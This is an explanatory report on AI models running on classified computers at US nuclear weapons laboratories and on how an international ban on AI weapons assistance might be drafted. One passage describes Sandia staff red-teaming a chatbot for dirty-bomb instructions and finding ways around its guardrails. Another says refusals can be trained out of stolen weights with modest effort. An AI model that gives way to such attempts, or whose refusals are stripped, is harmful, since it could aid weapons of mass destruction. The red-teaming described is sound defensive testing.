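# AI models and classified data at nuclear weapons laboratories

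## What nuclear weapons laboratories do and what they keep secret

A nuclear weapons laboratory is a state laboratory that designs or maintains nuclear weapons. The United States has three: Los Alamos and Sandia, based in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore in California. Since 2025 their scientists have used commercial AI models on a computer reserved for secret work. AI companies train the public versions of these models to refuse help with nuclear weapons, but weapons work is a large part of what the laboratories use them for. Mike Lang, who directs the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos, told Joshua Keating for the Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) that AI analysis of the laboratory's secret data could make weapon parts cheaper, easier and safer to manufacture.

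An international ban on AI help with weapons of mass destruction would have to address both kinds of model. Covering every AI system would outlaw work that the US government is funding and expanding, but exempting governments would leave out the models likely to contain the most knowledge of weapons.

### The three laboratories

Los Alamos (founded in 1943) and Livermore (1952) designed the nuclear part of every US weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2024), a background report for Congress. Sandia (1949) designs the other parts, such as power sources and electronics, and fits the warhead to the missile or aircraft that carries it. Companies and universities run the laboratories under contract to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a partly independent agency within the Department of Energy. In 2022, about 11,300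 people worked on weapons at Los Alamos, 7,800 at Livermore and 14,100 at Sandia.

The laboratories do other science too. Keating met chemists at Los Alamos who were using AI to design radiation treatments for cancer. But weapons dominate the budgets. Tri-Valley CAREs, a group critical of Livermore, puts the weapons share of that laboratory's requested 2027 budget at roughly 89%. A model's presence at a weapons laboratory therefore suggests that it is used for weapons work, but a rule based on location alone would also cover the cancer research.

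### Stockpile stewardship

Until 1992, the United States relied partly on explosive tests to show that its nuclear weapons worked. It held its last test in September of that year. According to the National Academies' *Stockpile Stewardship Considerations*, President George H.W. Bush signed a law in October that stopped testing for nine months, and President Clinton then extended the pause. Every president since had kept to it as of August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). The pause is voluntary. A treaty banning all nuclear explosions opened for signature in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has never entered into force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so.

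Most of the current US stockpile dates from the 1970s and 1980s, and its makers did not intend it to last indefinitely, according to NNSA's *The U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*. Stockpile stewardship is the program for judging, without detonating a weapon, whether weapons with decades-old parts will still work. Technicians take weapons apart and look for signs of aging. Physicists run "subcritical" experiments on weapon materials, which stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction; the United States had done 34 of these by August 2025. The results go into computer simulations of the whole weapon. Each year, the directors of the three laboratories and the general or admiral in charge of US nuclear forces send their assessment of the weapons' safety and reliability to the president and Congress through the secretaries of energy and defense. Physics Today's *The big science of stockpile stewardship*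 describes this approach as a move from confidence based on explosive tests to confidence based on "validated simulation", meaning simulation that scientists have checked against real measurements.

In *How the U.S. Maintains Its Nuclear Arsenal*, published by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a former chief scientist of NNSA argues that the substitute for explosive testing is better than the tests were. The old tests used specially instrumented devices rather than the exact weapons in service, their designers usually built them to succeed, and a test could show that a weapon worked while revealing little about why. The former chief scientist is judging their own program, but these criticisms of the old tests are specific and plausible. Others want to resume explosive testing, including a former official of the first Trump administration, who argued in 2024 that the United States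 should test new weapons to stay ahead of Russia and China combined. In the autumn of 2025, President Trump told the Department of War to start testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy tests nuclear weapons, not the Department of War, and that later statements from the administration did not clarify whether Trump meant explosions. The budget request of April 2026 had no line for testing nuclear weapons, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026).

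Stewardship has never been fully separate from making new weapons, and the two are now drawing closer. NNSA uses its simulations both to manage aging and to design new systems, and it bases new warheads on what it learned from past tests. In April 2026 its head told Congress that NNSA would "no longer be defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would focus on weapons production (Williams, 2026). The agency is running seven warhead modernization programs at once. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026), it asked for $27.4 billion for weapons work in 2027, 35% more than Congress had enacted in regular funding for 2026, and a Senate committee has told it to give Congress one briefing covering its use of AI "to support weapons design and stockpile stewardship". This overlap makes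 it harder to draft a ban that permits AI for stewardship but forbids it for design, because the laboratories do not separate the two in their own work.

### The test archive

Between 1945 and 1992 the United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests by its own count. Scientists trust a simulation when it reproduces real events, and with no new tests being run, the records of the old ones are the only data they have for checking simulations of a full nuclear explosion. Greg Spriggs, a Livermore physicist who spent years rescuing decaying films of atmospheric tests, said in *Physicist declassifies rescued nuclear test films* (2017) that the aim was to give future weapon physicists benchmark data for checking their codes. The records also give the United States an advantage over its rivals. The Congressional Research Service reports one nonproliferation analyst's warning that renewed US testing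 would free Russia and China to test too and catch up, since they have run far fewer tests and have weaker computing tools.

Much of this material at Los Alamos is in the National Security Research Center, a secret library that opened in 2019 and holds tens of millions of items. *Archives for the future* (Snead, 2026) describes staff scanning the paper in bulk, at an image quality good enough for AI search tools, and recording what the laboratory's experts know. Los Alamos and Livermore ran their own tests and kept their own files, so each has to ask the other for drawings and results (Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Voyage of discoveries*, 2021). No one could read all of an archive this large, spread over eight decades and more than one institution, which is much of the appeal of having an AI model read it.

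The test record has gaps that no machine can fill. If designers mostly built tests to succeed, the record will include many devices that worked and few that came close to failing. A model trained on it would presumably be worst at judging how close an aging weapon is to failure, which is the most important question in stewardship. Some of the existing data is also out of a model's reach. Keating saw a robotic tape library at Los Alamos whose contents are so sensitive that the laboratory keeps them off any accessible network.

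Nuclear weapons research and computing have developed together. In 1943 Nicholas Metropolis and Richard Feynman, two physicists at Los Alamos, had a team of people with desk calculators race IBM punch-card machines on the same problem. The people kept pace for two days, then tired. Los Alamos scientists later used ENIAC, an early electronic computer, to test whether a thermonuclear weapon was feasible. They built their own machine, MANIAC, in the early 1950s, and in 1976 installed the Cray-1, then the fastest computer in the world. Livermore now has El Capitan, NNSA's first exascale machine, which can do a billion billion calculations a second. The latest step, announced in August 2025, is the installation of OpenAI's models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer on a secret network (NNSA 2025). Aric Hagberg, who leads the laboratory's computational sciences division, told Keating that "for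 the very first time" on a really big scale the laboratory was not in the lead.

### Restricted Data

Most US government secrets are secret because an official decided that they should be, under an order from the president. Nuclear weapons information works differently. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a separate legal category for it, called Restricted Data, and the act of 1954 that replaced the first one kept the category. The Code of Federal Regulations, the collected rules of US agencies, defines it as "all data" on three subjects:

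- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, which chiefly means plutonium and enriched uranium
- the use of that material to produce energy

The only exceptions are data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

The definition of Restricted Data covers "all data" on subjects such as weapon design, with no exception for information that first appears as the output of an AI model. If a physicist works out something new about weapon design, the rules presume that it is Restricted Data from that moment, before any official has seen it. The presumption lasts until the director of the Department of Energy's Office of Classification decides otherwise. People often call such information "born secret". Lawyers dispute how far the government can enforce this idea against private citizens, but the laboratories follow it in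 their work.

Restricted Data is a category, and each piece of it also has a level (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret) based on how much harm a leak would do. Secret means that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "serious damage to the national security". A document or computer marked Secret/Restricted Data holds nuclear weapons information at this middle level. The Department of Energy's *A Classification Overview of Restricted Data (RD) and Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)* (2010), a brochure for newly cleared staff, explains that only the department can declassify Restricted Data and that, unlike some other secrets, it never becomes public automatically with age. A neighboring category, Formerly Restricted Data, is still secret despite its name and covers the military side, such as the number and location of weapons.

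### Where an AI model keeps what it knows

Whether an AI model contains secrets depends on how its owner has used it. For example, a bakery chain whose recipes are trade secrets might want a model to answer its bakers' questions.

The bakery starts with a finished model from an AI company. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. The company set the weights by running huge amounts of text through the model and adjusting them a little at a time so that the model got better at predicting the next word. Everything the model can do with a question about yeast comes from the weights. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model or alter it, for instance by training away the refusals that the company built in.

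When a baker types a question, the model produces an answer through a process called inference, which does not change its weights. The bakery may log the conversation in a separate file.

The model has not yet been given the bakery's recipe for rye bread. The simplest remedy is retrieval. A search program finds the recipe in the bakery's files and adds it to the model's input along with the baker's question. The model uses the recipe for that answer, and its weights still do not change. If the bakery deletes the recipe from its files, later searches will not find it. The search program can also check who is asking, so that an apprentice's question never retrieves the recipe for the famous cake.

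Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The bakery trains the model further on a fairly small set of examples, such as two thousand questions with the answers its head baker would give. The usual purpose is to shape how the model responds, including which units it uses, how long its answers are, and which questions it declines. The model can also retain facts from the examples.

Continued pretraining goes further. The bakery takes every recipe, oven log and note on a failed batch since it opened, and trains the model on all of it by the same next-word method the AI company used. Now much of the knowledge is in the weights. The model might connect this week's flat loaves with a bad flour delivery in 1988, which no search would have turned up because nobody knew to look. But the bakery can no longer point to the numbers that hold the rye recipe and delete them, and a thief who copies the weights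 may get the recipe too. (Usage is loose here, and some people call any further training fine-tuning.)

A laboratory can keep the computer that runs an AI model disconnected from the internet and all other outside networks, which is called an air gap. The AI company then cannot see the questions or switch the model off remotely. A person can still carry a disk in or out, which is how the model's weights got there. An air gap also has no effect on what the model will tell someone sitting at the keyboard.

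The laboratories' secrets include records of past nuclear tests. Vox calls the results of those tests "training data" for AI, a phrase that could cover anything from retrieval, where a model looks up files, to continued pretraining, where the data changes the model's weights. Retrieval leaves the secrets in files that the laboratory already knows how to guard, but after continued pretraining, people may be able to extract them from the weights.

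### The rule in question

A weapons-assistance ban is an international rule that forbids AI systems from helping to make weapons of mass destruction. No treaty containing such a ban is in force as of December 2026. Older treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons forbid some kinds of help, but none mentions AI. A new treaty would almost certainly face demands for a state exemption, a clause that lets governments do some of what the ban forbids everyone else. The states with weapons laboratories would press hardest for this exemption, and if they didn't join, the ban would not cover their models.

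Whether to grant the exemption, and how wide to make it, depends on facts that a drafter has to settle first. The drafter needs to know which models run on which computers and under whose control, and then what those models contain, since a public model that looks up secret files calls for different treatment from one trained on them. The drafter can then ask what existing law already forbids or protects, and only after that choose the wording of a new rule. Working out how to check compliance comes last, but it limits the wording from the start, because inspectors would have to confirm what a secret model is for without learning the weapon designs it may contain.

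## Running a company's AI model on a classified weapons computer

The best-documented case of a company's model on a classified weapons computer is OpenAI's o3 on Venado, at Los Alamos. o3 is a reasoning model, trained by OpenAI to work through a problem at length before answering. Seven months passed between the agreement and the launch.

### From agreement to launch

On January 30, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's newest reasoning models on Venado and move the machine to a classified network, where scientists from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia would share it. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) added that Microsoft would take part, but did not commit to a specific model. The laboratory and the company had already worked together to test how well an earlier model, o1, could reason and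 to study whether OpenAI's models might help someone make a biological weapon.

According to Vox, OpenAI delivered the weights of o3 in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases under armed guard. The weights contained no nuclear secrets when they arrived. The guards were presumably there to prevent copying or tampering on the way.

Accounts differ on when Venado changed networks. Vox gives August 2025. *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025), published in May, describes the move as upcoming. On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running and that the move had happened "earlier this year". These dates leave it unclear whether o3 ever ran on Venado while the machine was still used for open science.

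Venado has 2,560 Grace Hopper chips, made by Nvidia. Each joins an ordinary processor to a graphics processor, which does most of the computation when an AI model runs. (Another 920 chips have only ordinary processors, so Vox counts 3,480 in total.) Scientists type questions at their desks, much as the public does with ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start: "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it." Researchers had been using Venado to study new materials, disease and the power grid, and the move cut off a number of their projects.

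Los Alamos said it would now use the model for work such as studying how plutonium ages and guarding against biological threats. The first is a stewardship question. Neither the laboratory nor OpenAI mentioned training o3 on secret data. If scientists only ask it questions and give it documents to read, its weights are the same as when they arrived in the briefcases.

### On site or in a company's cloud

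The first chatbot available to staff in the US nuclear weapons complex, SandiaAI Chat, ran in a company's cloud, on computers that the company owns and customers reach over a network. Sandia opened it to employees in May 2024. According to Sandia Lab News' *SandiaAI chat*, it is a separate copy of ChatGPT in a part of Microsoft's cloud reserved for Sandia, and neither Microsoft nor OpenAI receives the questions or answers. Staff may therefore enter some sensitive material, but nothing classified. Developers built it in 27 working days and tested it for six months. More than 10,000 people soon tried it, mostly for everyday tasks such as writing code and clearer emails.

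SandiaAI Chat and Venado run models from the same company, but a leak from Venado would be much more serious. It could expose weapon designs, whereas if Microsoft failed to keep Sandia's data separate, outsiders might see sensitive business information. Venado's model is kept on site, on a network with no outside connection, so the laboratory does not have to rely on a company's promise that it cannot see the questions. Scientists can also use the model alongside the secret files and simulation codes they already work with.

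In exchange, the laboratory has to buy, power, cool and eventually replace the computer. Grider told Vox that a supercomputer at Los Alamos used to last five or six years and now lasts three to five. The company has to let a copy of its weights leave its buildings and trust the laboratory to guard it.

Livermore did not need a company's consent because it used open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. In *LLamaMe (LLM) API and RAGged LLaMa*, a talk to the laboratory's computer users, Livermore's Otto Venezuela (2025) reported that such models had been available in all three of its network zones, including the classified one, since April 2025. That was a month before the briefcases reached Los Alamos. The model in the classified zone was Meta's Llama 3.3, running on four graphics processors. A companion program uses retrieval to answer scientists' questions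 about documents they upload, and Livermore chose software that works offline.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory also gives each user up to $500 a year to spend on commercial models, but its guidance forbids using them with classified data. Users pay nothing for open-weight models in the classified zone, but these are usually weaker than the best commercial models of the same date. That difference is the main argument for the work Los Alamos did to run o3 on a classified computer.

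On June 30, NNSA (2026) announced an "enterprise cloud" for nuclear secrets classified as Secret/Restricted Data, set up with Amazon Web Services. It is the first cloud authorized to process such data for the whole weapons complex. NNSA wants the laboratories and the factories that make weapon parts to use it to share design tools, simulations and data. NNSA will also use it for its first projects under the Genesis Mission, the White House program for AI in science. The announcement does not name an AI model or specify where the servers are or which Amazon employees can reach them.

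NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, argued for using the cloud that day at an Amazon conference. GovCIO Media's *NNSA Chief Warns AI Race Demands Government Move Faster* quotes Williams calling all US government spending on AI "a rounding error" compared with industry's. Williams argued that an agency that takes five to seven years to buy a computer system will find it obsolete by the time it works. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that for 30 years NNSA's simulations of nuclear explosions made it a leading customer for the world's fastest computers, able to influence what manufacturers built, but that it has no such position in AI.

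Amazon had an obvious interest in hearing this, but the argument about speed is good. It is less relevant to security. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, warns that every additional partner or cloud connection gives an attacker another way in. The warning is mainly about unclassified research clouds that many institutions share, so it applies only partly to a closed system for Restricted Data. It does apply to the company's staff and equipment, which are no longer housed at the laboratory.

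A ban on AI models "at weapons laboratories" would cover o3 on Venado but might not cover the same model doing the same work on Amazon's cloud servers.

### Whether the model refuses

AI models have two kinds of guardrails. Training makes a model inclined to refuse certain requests, and that inclination is in the weights, so it goes with them when they are moved to a classified computer. Companies also run filters on their own computers that block a question or flag a conversation for someone to review later, and these filters don't move with the weights.

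SandiaAI Chat had both, and Sandia's cybersecurity staff tested them by trying to get the model to explain how to build a dirty bomb, an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material. They found a few ways around the protections and reported them to Microsoft. Sandia staff check any conversation that the filters flag, and at the time of the article every flag had been a false alarm. Standard guardrails interfere little with how Sandia uses the model, because people writing emails and computer code seldom need to ask about bombs.

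On a classified network, the same guardrails would hinder the work Los Alamos described. A model that refused to discuss how plutonium behaves in a warhead would be useless for it. A laboratory could accept the standard model's refusals or ask the company for a version that refuses less.

The risk of theft is a serious reason to keep the standard version. A model that willingly helps with weapons is dangerous wherever a copy ends up, whereas a thief who steals the standard version still has to remove its refusals. That takes only modest skill and computing power, so the protection is limited. Those same refusals would also defeat most of the purpose of installing the model, which is to help with weapons work.

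NNSA seems to have chosen special guardrails. *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (Williams, 2026), an article written to reassure readers about AI in weapons work, says that the commercial model behind Aires Tide, an AI-designed test vehicle, came with guardrails "specially configured for national security use cases". Williams does not name the model or explain what the configuration changed. It could mean fewer refusals, different filters, or extra limits on who may ask what. Fewer refusals is the most likely reading, because Williams then describes a different safeguard, which is that the model runs on air-gapped classified computers and only the US government gets its answers.

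The Defense Department, which is separate from NNSA, has been more explicit. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) uses documents from a public-records lawsuit to show that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". This is evidence of what government customers ask for, but it does not establish what OpenAI put on Venado.

If Williams's account is right, safety in the laboratories depends much more on who can access the model than on which requests the model refuses. An international rule requiring every copy of a model to refuse weapons questions would prohibit this arrangement, while a rule that required testing only the public version would not affect it.

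### Who reviews the uses

In January 2025 OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" for the laboratories' nuclear work and AI safety advice from its researchers with security clearances. It described the nuclear work as "focused on reducing the risk of nuclear war" and on securing nuclear materials and weapons around the world.

OpenAI can review uses of its public service by looking at conversations, but it can't do this from outside an air-gapped machine. To review uses there, it would have to approve kinds of work in advance or send cleared employees into the laboratory to look at the conversations. OpenAI did not say which it meant or whether it could stop a use it objected to.

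A company's review would at least let someone outside the weapons program object. But few of the company's employees will have the clearances or the knowledge of physics to judge a request, and the company wants to keep its customer. Many people would also find it odd for a private firm to decide what a government may do with its own weapons program. The alternative is for the laboratory to review its own use, as Sandia does with flagged conversations. At Livermore, anyone who wants to install a downloaded model has to write down what it is for, who will use it and what data it will process, and take any doubts to a security officer. These checks are meant to protect data and computers, and they don't cover whether the model is helping to design a weapon, which is routine work at Livermore.

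Officials have described a wider range of uses since OpenAI made its promise. When Vox's reporter visited in January 2026, the head of AI at Los Alamos talked about cheaper and safer weapon parts. In September 2026 Williams wrote that the Genesis Mission's computers, including Venado, would help "improve warhead designs". This work fits the description of reducing the risk of nuclear war only loosely, although believers in deterrence would defend that description. OpenAI may have reviewed and approved these uses, or some of the work may run on another company's model. Without published terms, a drafter should give little weight to a company's promise of review.

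### Getting a newer model in

Companies update their public models every few months, and users get the new version automatically. A model on an air-gapped machine doesn't change until someone carries in new files. Los Alamos and OpenAI did not explain in their announcements how they would replace o3. The obvious way is to repeat the May 2025 procedure, with another delivery of weights and another round of approval and testing.

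Livermore's guidance for staff who want to download a model themselves is the closest public description of what such approval involves. The user first identifies the model's exact version and source, and records a checksum if there is one. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The next step is to check the model's country of origin. The Department of Energy forbids models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on its equipment, including copies that run entirely offline.

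The file format also matters. Some formats hold only numbers, but others can contain hidden instructions that run when the computer opens the file, so a poisoned model could attack a secret network from the inside. Livermore tells staff to treat a model download like a software installation. Users also have to check what the model was trained on, since a permitted model may have been trained on the output of a forbidden one. Finally, they have to check the license, which may restrict changes or certain fields of use.

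Slow updates have some advantages. Physicists who have spent months learning where a model goes wrong can keep relying on what they learned, and colleagues can repeat a calculation with the same version. An old model can also use new facts, because retrieval can supply documents written after its training ended. But better reasoning requires new weights, and AI has improved so quickly that a model can fall far behind within a year. Williams's argument for the cloud is strongest here, because a cloud company could bring approved models into one classified environment for every site at once, though each model would still have to pass inspection before it entered.

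### What runs there now

Los Alamos has not publicly named a successor to o3 on Venado. The laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (August 2026) still listed Venado first among its strengths in AI, but did not name a model. At Livermore, John Westlund's April presentation to outside reviewers, *Grounded, Governed, and Scalable* (2026), included a diagram of AI services with the label "o3" but did not indicate where that model runs. Williams's article in September called the model behind Aires Tide a "frontier" one. Because o3 dates from the spring of 2025 and no longer fits that word, the laboratories have probably installed something newer, though this inference rests on that word alone.

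| System | Laboratory | Most sensitive data it may hold | Named models | Available since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SandiaAI Chat, in Microsoft's cloud | Sandia | Sensitive but unclassified | ChatGPT, version not given | May 2024 |
| LLamaMe, on site | Livermore | Classified, in one of three zones | Llama 3.3, with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B planned in October 2025 | April 2025 |
| Venado, on site | Los Alamos, shared by all three | Classified | o3 | August 2025 |
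| Enterprise cloud, with Amazon | The whole weapons complex | Secret/Restricted Data | None | June 2026 |

Two larger machines, Mission and Vision, are on order for Los Alamos, and neither is in full service. Vox reported that both would start work in the summer of 2026. In July, however, NNSA (2026) said they would be fully deployed in 2027 and 2028, and it expected only a first server for testing at Los Alamos that summer. Mission is for classified work only, while Vision is for open science and will take over the kind of research that Venado supported before it moved to classified work.

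Los Alamos National Laboratory's newsletter *Improving Time-To-Insight for National Security Science with ATS-5, Called Mission* (June 2026) describes Mission as three computers with shared storage. Ranger will run the most complex weapon simulations. Sandstone will run simulations and train AI models, including ones with more than 500 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Starlight will run frontier models for inference. In Starlight, 72 graphics processors share their memory, so a model too large for one chip can run across many without slowing down much. The laboratory expects Mission's new chips to run AI models up to 15 times as fast as Venado's.

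Starlight is planned for delivery first, in November 2026. Sandstone and Ranger should follow in September 2027, and Los Alamos plans to put Mission into regular classified use in March 2028. Until then, Venado remains the laboratory's main classified machine for AI.

Today, a laboratory that runs a company's finished model on Venado looks different from one that trains its own model. Mission will make the two harder to distinguish. Its equipment for running and training models will share the same storage, and the newsletter describes a single purpose for the whole machine, which includes designing, assessing and certifying weapons. An inspector who knew only what hardware Los Alamos had bought could not tell whether the laboratory was running a company's model or training its own.

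### Other countries' weapons laboratories

Four other institutions do broadly comparable work for their governments: Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), the military branch of France's atomic energy commission (CEA), the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP) and Russia's VNIIEF, in the closed city of Sarov. American sources are not enough to determine whether any of them uses language models for secret weapons work.

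The two American cases suggest that the outside world would notice little if other states ran AI models on classified weapons computers. Los Alamos and OpenAI wanted publicity, and OpenAI's chief product officer came to the laboratory for the launch. Livermore's classified service needed only a downloaded file and four graphics processors, and it came to light in slides for the laboratory's own computer users. Any state with a weapons laboratory could do what Livermore did without signing a contract. It might well prefer to, since Russian and Chinese security officers have as much reason to distrust a sealed American model as Livermore's have to distrust DeepSeek. A ban that relied on AI companies to report which governments they supply would therefore have missed Livermore's service, though it would have detected the one at Los Alamos.

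## Judging what AI has contributed to weapons work

Anyone drafting a ban that would cover AI in weapons laboratories needs some idea of how much the models help, because a state that gains little from them could give them up with little loss, while one that expects to finish new warheads years sooner would insist on a wide exemption. Most of the public evidence comes from the White House's Genesis Mission, especially its test vehicle project, Aires Tide.

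### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. In the order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), he called for an effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

The order directs the Department of Energy to build an "American Science and Security Platform" that would connect supercomputers, secure cloud services, government data and robotic equipment for experiments and manufacturing. AI agents, which are models set up to carry out a series of steps on their own, would use the platform to explore possible designs and run experiments. The department would also train new models for specific scientific fields on the government's own data, which goes well beyond asking questions of a finished model such as o3. The department had 60 days to list at least 20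 scientific challenges, 120 days to choose the first data and models, and 270 days, until August 21, 2026, to try to show the platform working on one challenge.

The order does not mention nuclear weapons. Its list of priority fields includes nuclear energy, and the only hint of weapons work is a reference to "production plants, and national security sites" among the resources it would combine. It leaves the existing rules on secret data unchanged. The department must respect classification when it gives anyone access to data, and outside partners must respect it too. The order does not specify whether Restricted Data belongs on the platform, but NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, wrote in September 2026 that Genesis would use the government's "unique classified datasets".

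The order also came without money. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025), in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, pointed out that a president cannot create funding or new legal powers by executive order. The closest funding they found was $150 million, available through September 2026, that Congress had given the department for "transformational artificial intelligence models". In July 2026, the White House announced more than $5 billion for the mission, with more than 15 agencies contributing (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). That total includes medical and space research, so it is a poor guide to spending on weapons.

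### The seven nuclear challenges

In February 2026 the Department of Energy published 26 Genesis Mission challenges. Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* counted seven that focus on nuclear weapons and national security. The descriptions below come from the department's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*.

| Challenge | What AI would do | Gain the department expects |
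|---|---|---|
| Emergency response | Combine radiation readings, simulations and intelligence reports during a nuclear incident | Response within hours instead of days |
| Historic data | Turn paper reports, photographs and drawings, including records of weapon tests, into files that simulations can use | About a tenth of the manual cataloging |
| Experiments | Schedule experiments, adjust them while they run and analyze the results | Fewer costly physical tests |
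| Design and production | Improve a weapon's design and its manufacturing plan together | New weapons "in a fraction of the traditional time and cost" |
| Nonproliferation | Search satellite images and other data for signs of illicit nuclear work | Warnings in near real time |
| Safety paperwork | Read safety rules, then draft analyses and work plans for hazardous facilities | Over 50% less time on planning and documents |
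| Forensics | Work out where nuclear material or bomb debris came from | An end to delays of several days |

Emergency response, nonproliferation and forensics are defensive, and the other four mainly serve the US arsenal. The department is most openly enthusiastic about joining design to production, which it expects to be "nothing short of a revolution in weapons design and production".

The count of seven is low. It leaves out a challenge on materials for "strategic deterrence", which would have AI agents invent and test ways of purifying plutonium, cutting months of work to days. Bahrad Sokhansanj, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI who used to work at Livermore, told Scientific American that many of the remaining challenges also have military uses. A better particle accelerator, for example, can help show how particles behave inside a weapon.

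Sorting models by purpose is harder than the table suggests, as the forensics challenge shows. The department wants AI that can help reconstruct a bomb from its debris. A model that does this well has to contain a lot of information about how bombs are built, and someone who stole it could use that information for another purpose. A ban based on what models contain would therefore forbid a tool for tracing a nuclear attack.

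In July 2026 the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission expanded its list of challenges to 33, FedScoop reported. One of the new challenges is about designing conventional and nuclear weapons. AI agents would turn requirements into simulations, plan tests and pick out the results that most need an expert's attention. The stated goal is to shorten development "from years to months".

The February list had a separate entry for the historic archive, which the department wanted to scan for research, design and production, and also for stewardship, safety and treaty verification. The July list has no such entry, but it calls for using AI tools to translate historical information about the stockpile into design choices for components and whole weapons, and into evaluations of the existing stockpile. On both lists the same records serve maintenance and design, so an archive model built for one purpose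 would differ little from one built for the other.

### Aires Tide

Aires Tide is an 11-foot metal cone full of instruments that measure the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would encounter in flight to its target. The three weapons laboratories built it with NNSA's Kansas City plant, and NNSA (2026) announced it on June 24 as the first tangible demonstration of the Genesis platform. It was then displayed at a fair on the National Mall in Washington.

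Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, gave the clearest account of the AI's job in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*. He said the team had connected an AI model to the engineering simulations it already used. For example, to design a bracket that holds the payload in a certain place and stays cool during flight, an engineer used to set up each possible design by hand, run a simulation and compare the results. Now the model does this work and offers several options, and the engineer chooses. Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* adds that the team used AI to decide the vehicle's internal shape, including where to put sensors and power connections.

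The computing ran partly on Venado, where Los Alamos has OpenAI's o3, and partly on El Capitan at Livermore, which simulated heat flow and vibration. SIGNAL Media also lists a machine for AI called ANATO and a model it calls "OpenAI Version 3". No OpenAI product that would fit has that exact name, so SIGNAL Media most likely means o3. If so, the commercial model that Williams called "frontier" and credited with the design was already several months old when the project started, and Williams's use of the word is weak evidence that the laboratories have installed anything newer.

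The team worked from October 2025 to March 2026 and made several vehicles, beginning with a carbon-fiber prototype in January. It then 3D-printed the final body from a heat-resistant nickel alloy, as seven nested pieces, in less than six days. Because the work began a month before the executive order, the Genesis Mission can't have been the reason Aires Tide was started, though it may have helped to finish it.

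In May, Sandia's team lifted two scaled-down vehicles by balloon at an army test site in Utah and dropped them from 32,000 feet. Sandia describes the one it dropped on May 19 as half-size. The team recovered one of the two vehicles, and NNSA called both tests successful.

The drops gave useful data on shock, vibration and stability but could provide little on heat. Even with no air resistance, an object falling 32,000 feet would reach only about 440 meters per second, whereas the warhead of a long-range missile enters the atmosphere at roughly 7 kilometers per second. Handling heat was one of the main things the team had asked the AI to improve. The public accounts also mention wind-tunnel tests, which may have provided some data on heat, but give no results.

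### How much faster and cheaper

According to NNSA, the laboratories developed Aires Tide "15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing". The agency gives no dollar cost for Aires Tide or the traditional vehicle used for comparison.

Sandia says that designing, building and testing such vehicles took five months and would normally take about two years, which makes the work about five times as fast (24 / 5 = 4.8). For it to be seven times as fast, the normal time would have to be 35 months. If the two years would normally include a first flight, the fair comparison is with the time from October to the drops in May. That is more than seven months, which makes the project only about three times as fast.

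NNSA's comparison is with traditional "manufacturing", so the sevenfold figure may cover only the time needed to make a vehicle once the design exists. The cost figure is also ambiguous. Deborah Frincke, a deputy director at Sandia, said the laboratory was "producing these vehicles in weeks, at 15 times lower costs than traditional methods", which sounds like the cost of making one more copy. A figure for the whole project would include months of salaries at four sites and time on two of the world's largest computers, and would probably show a much smaller saving. Turner told SIGNAL Media that Sandia has data for comparing both time and cost, so the laboratory could clarify what the figures cover.

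A good deal of the saving evidently came from the printer, and AI's share is unclear. Sandia says that printing the seven pieces together "significantly reduced time and cost". Turner said that standard manufacturing would have taken "forever" and cost much more. There are clearly other ways to make flight tests cheaper that have little to do with language models. Sandia has another inexpensive vehicle, SkyFox, for testing hypersonic flight. Sandia National Laboratories' *Developing new and improved safety technology for nuclear weapons* attributes its low cost to off-the-shelf electronics, 3D-printed metal and a parachute that lets the team reuse the vehicle.

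AI probably contributed something. Turner said engineers had been spending "99%" of their time setting up simulations. Even if the true share was half that, handing the job to a model would free much of their time. A model might also find better designs, since it can try many more options than a person has patience for. Sandia could measure the effect by giving a second team the same requirements and printer but no AI. Neither NNSA nor Sandia has reported such a comparison.

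The engineers said that one difficulty was getting all the sites to communicate and share design files. Faster design would not fix that, and a real weapons program involves more sites and stricter rules on who may see what.

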